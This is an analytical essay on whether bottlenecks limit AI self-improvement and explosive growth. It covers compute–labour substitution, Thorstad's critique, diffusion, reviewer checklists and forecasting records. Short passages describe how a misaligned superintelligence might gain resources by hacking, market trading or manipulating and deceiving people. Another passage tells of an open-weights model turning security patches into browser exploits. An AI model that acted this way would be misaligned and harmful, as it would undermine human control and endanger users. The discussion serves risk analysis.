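If the missing ideas could come from AI systems themselves, progress might speed up a great deal. An AI that improves AI research would help build a better AI, which would improve research further. Many arguments about catastrophic risk depend on how fast this loop could run, because a fast loop would leave little time to notice and correct mistakes. Sceptics reply that some part of the work will always hold the loop back.

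The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the basic point in 1967 about computers with many processors. Suppose a fraction p of a job can run s times faster while the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI automates 90 per cent of the work, the last 10 per cent still takes a tenth of the original time. The speed-up therefore can't exceed tenfold, even if AI does its part instantly. If AI does its part only ten times as fast as people do, the speed-up is about fivefold.

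The fractions here are fractions of time, and AI researchers spend a lot of their time waiting for experiments. If a project is 60 per cent waiting for training runs and 40 per cent thinking and programming, then making the thinking and programming instant would shorten it by only 40 per cent.

This theorem applies to a fixed job. Even then, a tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of research into one, and automating half of the remaining work would raise the limit to twentyfold. Researchers can also change the job. If thinking became almost instant and experiments stayed slow, they would plan each experiment more carefully and run fewer of them. How far they can replace experiments with thinking is an empirical question, which economists describe with a production function.

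### Research labour and computing power

Let L be the amount of research labour, from people or AI, and K the computing power available for experiments. A standard formula for the research they produce together, giving the two equal weight, is

Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. When σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra computing power. The higher σ is, the more easily labour can make up for missing chips.

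With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 2 / (1/L + 1/K)

Start with L and K both at 1, so that Y is also 1. Ten times as much labour raises Y to 1.82, and a thousand times as much raises it to 1.998. Even unlimited labour can at most double the output until computing power grows. The ceiling depends very strongly on σ:

| Elasticity σ | Most that unlimited research labour can multiply output |
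|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 512 |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

Between 0.5 and 0.9, the answer goes from a modest acceleration to something that would look like an explosion to anyone living through it.

In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared how much computing power each company used per researcher with the price of computing relative to researchers' pay. When computing gets relatively cheaper, the size of the increase in computing per researcher shows how easily a company can substitute computing for researchers.

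Measuring computing power in raw operations gave a σ of about 2.6, which means no ceiling. Measuring it by the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of the most advanced models gave a σ of about −0.1. A negative elasticity makes no sense in this model, so the sensible reading is a value near zero, at which unlimited research labour adds nothing.

The two estimates disagree because the price of an operation fell over the decade while the price of a full-scale experiment rose as models got bigger. Which measure is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Raw operations are the better measure if tricks that help small models usually help large ones too, but the number of full-scale experiments is better if many tricks work only at full scale. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and data from four companies isn't enough to determine where.

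Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, argued in 2025 that the elasticity is probably close to 1. Economists' lower estimates mostly come from industries such as manufacturing and cover short periods, when firms can't easily reorganise. Huge numbers of very capable AI researchers could design smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and write more efficient programs. This is plausible, but it extrapolates far beyond anything a company has tried. A company could learn more by giving similar teams very different amounts of computing power and comparing their results.

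Epoch AI found in 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. This is indirect evidence that extra research labour has some value even without more chips, because the researchers would otherwise have little reason to use so much of it, though their employer pays the bill. Use that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, which the supply of chips can't support for long. The agents also run on chips that could otherwise run experiments, so AI labour uses up some of the input it is meant to replace.

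If σ is below 1, output has a ceiling, but the ceiling rises in proportion to K. With σ at 0.5, computing power that grows 2.5-fold a year would raise the ceiling from 2 to 5 after one year and to 12.5 after two. Better algorithms also raise it by getting more out of each chip. According to Epoch AI, new training techniques and better data cut the cost of developing a model of a given ability by about two-thirds each year. But if the computing power needed for a full-scale experiment grows as fast as the total supply, the number of experiments stays the same and the ceiling rises much less.

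Electrical transformers, transmission lines and chip-packaging plants take years to build, so computing power is unlikely to jump within months, whatever AI researchers discover. A sudden explosion would therefore have to come mostly from software. That would be nearly impossible if σ is low, and the world would have years of warning, but if σ is near 1, the shortage of turbines would offer little protection.

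So far the evidence of acceleration is limited. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities in November 2026, which beat the previous record of 169 and was higher than expected from the earlier trend. Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI's contributions to research could speed up progress, but call the score "just one data point".

### Thorstad and the falling productivity of research

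A different objection is that the self-improvement loop would slow down because good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses it against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. He argues that the claim's defenders assume extraordinary growth without giving enough evidence for it. He doesn't argue that the outcome is physically impossible.

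The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a model in which an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad compares this with a 1960 extrapolation by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, who fitted the same kind of curve to the world's population and found that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. That date passed with a little over eight billion people alive. Growth had slowed because families started having fewer children decades earlier, not because of a law of nature or a lack of room.

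Thorstad's evidence that new ideas are getting harder to find comes from several industries. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than forty in the 1950s to fewer than one by the 2000s. Economists found that research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept pace with Moore's law only by using far more money and people.

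The chip figures can also support the other side. If chip capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times over those 43 years. Research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of capacity. If better chips could do chip research in proportion to their capacity, this would be more than enough for the loop to speed up. The 18-fold increase also works out to only about 7 per cent more research effort each year, and the supply of AI researchers could grow much faster than that.

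Thorstad makes a good point in reply, that chip capacity is not intelligence. He questions what it could mean for AI to have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. As with Naam's argument about self-improvement, nobody has measured how the difficulty grows, so neither side can put a number into its model. Thorstad's demand for stronger evidence is reasonable when someone confidently predicts an explosion. But it doesn't justify confidence that there won't be one, and knowing who bears the burden of proof isn't enough to decide how to prepare for a risk.

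### From research to the whole economy

Erdil and Besiroglu apply similar models to the economy in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They accept that ideas get harder to find, and use an estimate from US data that doubling research effort eventually gives about a third of a doubling in productivity (0.32). That alone is too little to make growth self-reinforcing. But if AI can replace workers, money can buy more AI workers as well as more machines, and both add to output.

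Suppose that increasing all the machines and AI workers by 1 per cent raises output by β per cent. Growth accelerates if β + 0.32 is greater than 1, that is, if β exceeds 0.68. If doubling them doubles output, β is 1, which easily meets the condition. Land, energy and other inputs that people can't increase quickly would lower β, but they would have to matter a great deal to push it below 0.68.

A second model leaves out new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the hardware to match one human brain costs about $15,000 a year. At that cost, output could grow by 30 per cent a year if people saved at least 20 per cent of their income, as they do in many countries. The result is sensitive to the estimate of the brain's computation. At 10²³ operations a year, the figure the paper uses when it considers physical limits, the cost would be $50,000 and the required saving rate about 46 per cent.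 If computation per dollar improved at Epoch AI's rate of 49 per cent a year, the cost would fall back to $15,000 in three years.

The main weakness is that β may not stay constant. If energy or land is hard to replace, its importance grows as everything else becomes plentiful, and β falls. As with chips and researchers, whether this happens depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured under such conditions. Erdil and Besiroglu list production bottlenecks and regulation among the credible objections, but complain that critics rarely say how much growth a bottleneck would still allow. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even", and warn against placing much confidence in that figure.

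Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang made the case for bottlenecks in a 2023 essay for The Gradient, "Why Transformative Artificial Intelligence is Really, Really Hard to Achieve". They start from the economist William Baumol's observation that when some industries become very productive, the economy comes to depend on the ones that don't. Farming and manufacturing became far more productive, and most people in rich countries now work in services. Ramani and Wang expect AI to raise productivity unevenly too, because robots are clumsy, much human skill is tacit, and rules and habits change slowly. These obstacles are hard to remove, as the title suggests, but to show that they would stop growth for good, Ramani and Wang would have to name an essential task that AI can never do.

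### How fast AI spreads

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, attribute most of the delay to the spread of AI products through society. "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) distinguishes this stage from the invention of AI methods and the development of products that use them. Factories took about forty years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, especially where mistakes can kill people. They also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI but used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

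The AI Futures Project, which had published *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid self-improvement, replied in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (2025). It argued that people were already adopting chatbots unusually fast, often without waiting for their employers' permission. It also pointed out that an AI company can use its own systems for research as soon as they work, so self-improvement inside the company would not be delayed even if hospitals and factories took decades to adopt AI.

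Researchers have taken up AI quickly. Epoch AI found that in August 2026, 25 per cent of new mathematics papers acknowledged using it, up from 4 per cent in April. Mathematicians don't need a regulator's approval or a new building to use AI, so their uptake is little evidence of how fast hospitals will adopt it. But AI research also has few such obstacles, so it probably won't take forty years to adopt AI.

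Members of the two camps narrowed their disagreement in a joint essay in November 2025. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built a system that could do nearly everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. They still disagree mainly about whether it will arrive soon, which can't be determined from the history of electricity.

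Slow adoption can also make a risk worse. After developers publish a security fix, attackers can study it to find the weakness, and anyone who hasn't installed it yet is exposed. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, used such fixes to build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The attacker needs one working copy of the model, but the defence has to reach more than 200 million users. (Polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident.)

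## Checks a reviewer can apply

A reviewer can use eight questions to look for the same few mistakes about limits that recur in arguments about aeroplanes, atomic bombs and AI. The questions come from those cases and from research on forecasting and risk. They are not an established standard, and nobody has tested whether using them improves people's judgement.

1. Which of the four kinds of limit does the author claim, and does the evidence match it? This catches shortages and past failures that an author presents as laws. Many people took the Greenwald limit for a ceiling on the density of fusion plasma, though it only summarised earlier experiments.
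2. Does the claim cover every method, or just one? Authors often show that one approach fails and conclude that they all must. A cap on output length kept language models from writing out the longest puzzle solutions, but they could still write a short program that printed them.
3. How much headroom is there, in numbers? A limit can be real and still be too far away to matter. Landauer's bound is sound physics, but a current AI chip uses millions of times as much energy per operation.
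4. What would remove the barrier, at what cost and by when? This catches people who mistake a high price for an impossibility, as Bohr did with uranium-235. It also catches people who know that something is possible and forecast it without giving a date.
5. Is there an existence proof? A working example defeats the claim that nothing can do the job, but only for the job that the example does. Birds showed that flight was possible without showing that a machine could carry a person.
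6. Does the harm require anyone to pass the limit? Deep Blue beat Kasparov without playing perfect chess.
7. Would the author accept the same reasoning for the opposite conclusion? This catches double standards. Nobody has measured how hard it is to design a better mind, which weakens confident forecasts of runaway self-improvement and Ramez Naam's reassuring calculation alike.
8. What finding would make the author withdraw the claim? If there is no answer, no evidence can count against it. LeConte passes this check, because he gave up his argument from weight after Langley's measurements.

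Starting with the sixth question often saves time, because a limit offers no protection if the danger arises before AI reaches it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways AI might lead to human extinction. One is accident or misuse, such as people using AI to design biological weapons. The other is an AI that pursues its own goals against human interests, which usually assumes a system at least as capable as people. Even a proof that superintelligence is impossible would not reduce the danger of misuse.

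Public debates seldom reach the eighth question. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, complain that arguments about AI rarely end in precise forecasts that events could prove wrong. They now collect such forecasts every month from a panel of 339 experts.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

An argument can pass all eight checks and still contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. This matters most when the argument concludes that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety calculation gives the chance of a disaster only if the calculation is sound. Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the argument is sound. The chance that people actually care about is

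P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a 0.1 per cent chance of being unsound, and that the risk would then be one in a thousand. The formula gives

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so working out the original figure more precisely would hardly help.

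A 0.1 per cent chance of a serious flaw is not a harsh assumption. Ord and his colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher, though it may be lower in physics.

A claim that something is impossible only sets P(X|A), its probability if the argument is sound, to zero. When Bethe called igniting the atmosphere "simply impossible", the second term remained: the chance, however small, that his argument was flawed and the atmosphere would ignite. The same goes for absurdly small probabilities, because nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who studied the safety of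 the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰.

Ord and colleagues suggest looking for mistakes in three places: the theory, the model and the calculation. Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because his theory omitted radioactivity, which heats rock but had not yet been discovered. The designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb had an adequate theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, so the 1954 explosion was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 through a calculation mistake, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

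Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle collider in New York State, would create *strangelets*, hypothetical particles that might convert the whole Earth into a different kind of matter. An influential 1999 analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, but the safety case had a flaw. The argument took about 30 steps, and if each had even one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 per cent, far higher than the estimated risk.

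The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety argument, which relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays had not already destroyed the Earth. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would observe this even if most planets had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect and put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than before, so the argument's conclusion was still right despite the flaw.

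The method's main weakness is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and his colleagues admit that we have very little idea what number to use. If it were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the total in the worked example would fall almost exactly to the report's own figure. So the formula shows how much a reassuring number depends on a guess that safety reports usually leave out, but it can't be used to work out how dangerous a collider is.

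Ord and his colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, they say, so the two risks cancel out. The cases that need attention are those where someone can describe how the disaster might happen.

A second, independent argument greatly reduces the risk of error. The main safety study of the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons not to fear black holes. They should evaporate immediately. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. If they were stable and neutral, either they would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1 per cent chance of being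 wrong, and the errors were independent, all three would fail only one time in a million. But arguments that rest on the same theory can fail together, as can repeated votes by one language model.

The formula applies to alarming arguments too. Suppose someone argues that a catastrophe is 99 per cent certain, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the argument is unsound, in which case the risk is 5 per cent. The overall risk is then about 90 per cent, which is still terrible, but the chance of escape has risen from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent.

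### Two invented paragraphs

The first example is meant to reassure.

> AI will never be able to run an economy without people, so nobody needs to worry about losing control of it. Each new model takes several times as much computing power as the last, and the electricity grid can't keep up. Tests have also shown that language models break down on long tasks.

To say "never" is to claim an in-principle limit, but the evidence is a shortage of electricity and some failed tests. The shortage could last years, but the electricity that the International Energy Agency expects would still let the world's AI computing grow about sixteenfold in five years. The best-known failures happened when models had to write out a whole solution in one go, and splitting the task into single moves prevented them. Intelligent work also doesn't have to use much power, since the human brain uses little.

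The biggest gap concerns the harm. The author assumes that an AI can't threaten people while it still needs them. Swoboda and colleagues consider a similar argument, that a superintelligent AI would have to keep us alive to supply its chips and electricity. They answer that such a system could get what it needs by trading on financial markets, breaking into computers or manipulating people. Their answer assumes a very capable system, but it shows that dependence on people is not the same as being under their control. A better version might read:

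AI systems still depend on people to build power stations, chip factories and much else. Shortages of transformers and grid connections will probably slow the growth of computing capacity until about 2030, though capacity could still grow sixteenfold in five years. An economy that runs without people is therefore unlikely this decade, though this forecast would need revising if robots began to build and maintain data centres by themselves. People could lose control of important systems sooner, because an AI that needs people may still be able to deceive or pay them.

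The second example is meant to alarm.

> No law of physics prevents an AI from designing a better one, and computer scientists have proved that nobody can verify what a program will do. Runaway self-improvement is therefore coming, and nobody will be able to control the result.

As far as anyone knows, no law of physics prevents superintelligent AI, but that doesn't show that it is coming. No law of physics prevents a fusion power plant either, and people have been waiting for one since the 1950s. The same reasoning would imply that a perfectly safe superintelligent AI must be coming, which someone making the argument would presumably reject.

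The second statement gets the theorem wrong, because Rice's theorem doesn't stop engineers from verifying particular programs. Still, the author has a better argument available. Nobody can currently do this for a large language model, and a system that developers merely haven't verified may be as dangerous as one that they can't. The paragraph also needs a date, or at least an account of what the date depends on:

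AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, and their developers want them to do more. How much this speeds up progress depends on whether extra research labour can make up for a shortage of chips. Estimates of how far it can do so range from hardly at all to almost completely. If it largely can, new systems might follow one another within months, before developers had time to find their faults. Engineers can't yet prove that a large neural network is safe, so they would be relying on tests. Experiments inside AI companies could show how far research labour can make up for scarce chips.

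Both new versions are longer and would make worse headlines. The alarming one loses the word "therefore", but it is still alarming, and I doubt its author would lose much else.

### Famous mistakes and ordinary forecasts

Checks drawn from case histories may share those histories' bias towards sceptics who were wrong, and nobody has counted the denials that held up. Orac (2017), in *The Galileo Gambit 2017*, annotates a typical list of failed denials. The list includes the engineer William Siemens deploring the announcement of Edison's light bulb, and Edison dismissing alternating current, though Edison was not a neutral judge because he was promoting direct current at the time.

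In *Hazards of Prophecy* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke generalised from such cases that a "distinguished but elderly scientist" is almost certainly right when he calls something possible and "very probably wrong" when he calls it impossible. Clarke blamed some mistaken denials on a failure of nerve, in which the critic has all the facts but won't accept where they lead, and gave Newcomb as an example. He blamed others on a failure of imagination, in which the vital fact is still undiscovered. In 1835, for example, the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that we could never learn what the stars are made of, but within about thirty years astronomers were finding out by splitting starlight into its colours.

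Clarke's distinction is useful, but his rule about impossibility is a poor guide. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines or attempts to square the circle with ruler and compasses. The academicians were right about both, although physicists didn't establish the conservation of energy until the 1840s, and nobody proved that squaring the circle is impossible until 1882. SF Encyclopedia's *Clarke's Laws* records Isaac Asimov's 1977 correction that when the public rallies with great fervour to an idea that the elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right. Both rules judge a claim by who supports it, and a reviewer can do better by asking what evidence the scientist has.

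The optimistic half of Clarke's rule has exceptions too. *When You Shouldn’t Listen to a Distinguished but Elderly Scientist* (2018) discusses Michael Atiyah, one of the great mathematicians of the twentieth century, who announced in old age that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely linked to prime numbers. Other mathematicians were sceptical and never accepted the proof.

Clarke also made an optimistic version of the alarmist's mistake. Today in Science History's *Arthur C. Clarke Quotes* quotes him as claiming that anything theoretically possible will be achieved "if it is desired greatly enough". No failure could refute this, since Clarke could always reply that people hadn't wanted the thing enough. His own chapter shows how long the wait can be. Charles Babbage designed mechanical computers in the early nineteenth century and spent £17,000 of the government's money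 without finishing one. Clarke thought the machining of the time wasn't precise enough. He may have been wrong, because in 1991 the Science Museum in London completed one of Babbage's calculating machines to a precision that his contemporaries could have managed. Either way, about a century passed before anyone built a general-purpose computer.

Some studies avoid the bias by choosing the forecasters before looking at the results. Karnofsky's *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022) describes one that scored hundreds of predictions from the non-fiction of Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35 per cent. One of Heinlein's correct predictions was that there would be no time travel. *Futurist predictions*, which took its names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, found much lower accuracy, including 7 per cent for Ray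 Kurzweil and 3 per cent for Michio Kaku. Kurzweil's supporters had claimed 86 per cent for the same predictions.

Scores depend so much on who does the marking that nobody can work out a general rate at which forecasts come true. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked for systematic studies of forecasts ten or more years ahead and found only a few, all with serious limitations. The reasons forecasts fail are more informative than the percentages. Kurzweil often went wrong by assuming that exponential growth would continue, whereas the more accurate forecasters knew their subject in depth. *Futurism's Track Record* reports researcher Luke Muehlhauser's impression that educated opinion usually underestimates what will become feasible, while futurists judge feasibility better but expect it too soon. That fits Clarke well.

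A tournament that began in 2022 offers better data over a shorter period. It brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting, and 38 of its questions now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that they underestimated some developments and overestimated others. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of that happening by then, while experts had given 8.6 per cent. For the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes and the experts' was 600,000, but the actual figure was 10,000. Perhaps people underestimate how fast software improves and overestimate how fast they can build industrial plants, but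 a handful of questions can't establish that.

Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. These methods had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, anyone who predicts that a trend will soon stop should explain why. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts were mostly close, but fell 20 percentage points short on a cybersecurity test. Some of the forecasters had stressed how hard the test was instead of extending the trend. Extending a trend over decades is much riskier, as Kurzweil's record shows.

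The tournament also showed no relation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so a reviewer can't settle an argument about catastrophe by asking which side has the better forecasters.

### How experts' reasons fared in mathematics

A 2025 forecast shows why it helps to sort the reasons behind a forecast as well as score its result. LEAP's *Wave 2* asked 277 experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven well-known mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had solved only one in 25 years. The median expert gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027, 20 per cent by 2030 and 60 per cent by 2040.

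The doubters gave different kinds of reasons. Some thought that language models could only apply known techniques and that a solution would need an entirely new design. This was an unproven claim about an algorithmic limit. Others pointed out that the prize's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. This was a firm logistical barrier, but it only delays the prize money and doesn't affect how soon the problem can be solved.

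On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he worked with the AI model Claude, and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step of the proof's 17 million lines with several proof checkers. OpenAI had released a solution to another of the seven in September. One early success is enough to refute the claim that AI of the current kind could not do such work. It doesn't prove that 10 per cent was a bad estimate, since unlikely things happen, and the two-year rule still stands. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that at dinner the night before he heard the news, someone asked whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that one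 shouldn't be sure of such things any more.

### Long bottlenecks, blurred lines and legal barriers

For some decisions, a bottleneck lasting thirty years can be treated as an in-principle limit, because few governments plan that far ahead. An official planning next year's electricity supply, for example, can ignore fusion without asking what kind of limit is holding it back.

But "thirty years" is usually a rough average. Suppose a bottleneck has one chance in thirty of disappearing in any given year, which makes the average wait thirty years. The chance that it disappears within ten years is

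1 − (29/30)¹⁰ ≈ 0.29

A 29 per cent chance is far too high to ignore if the result could be a catastrophe. The figure also holds only if nobody tries much harder than before, and a frightened government may, as the United States did with uranium. More effort can't overcome an in-principle limit, so the only danger is that the argument for the limit is wrong.

Some limits are partly logistical and partly in-principle. The ceiling on the efficiency of today's transistors, for instance, depends on both physics and circuit design. Similarly, no law of nature forbids adding deuterium to the oceans, but nobody could add enough for them to sustain a fusion reaction. Rather than argue over how to label such cases, a reviewer can split the claim into its premises and ask what would make each one false. The transistor ceiling depends on thermal noise, which will still exist in fifty years, and on the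 number of switches per operation, which may change by then.

The most important objection, I think it is fair to say, concerns choice.

People can decide not to remove a bottleneck, and a law can forbid them to, but the checks assume it will be removed once the money arrives. Swoboda and colleagues quote the psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent "Doomsday Computer", which is "don't build one." They agree that the best time to intervene is before anyone builds a superintelligent AI, but say this works only if people can recognise a dangerous system in advance and cooperate to prohibit it, and they doubt both. When an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI, no leading laboratory joined.

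A reviewer should check "Nobody can stop AI development" like any other claim that something can't be done. It describes a failure to cooperate, which is a logistical bottleneck that a treaty or a frightening accident might remove. Past failures to pause development are decent evidence against voluntary pauses, but weak evidence about binding laws, which nobody had tried.

Physical bottlenecks can make such laws easier to enforce. Enriching uranium still takes large plants, which inspectors can look for, and training the most capable AI models takes many thousands of specialised chips. But this advantage fades as methods improve. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of developing a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the cost would fall to about a 240th of its starting level in five years. A law that covered only the largest training runs would by then miss systems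 as capable as the ones it was written to stop, unless legislators kept lowering the threshold.
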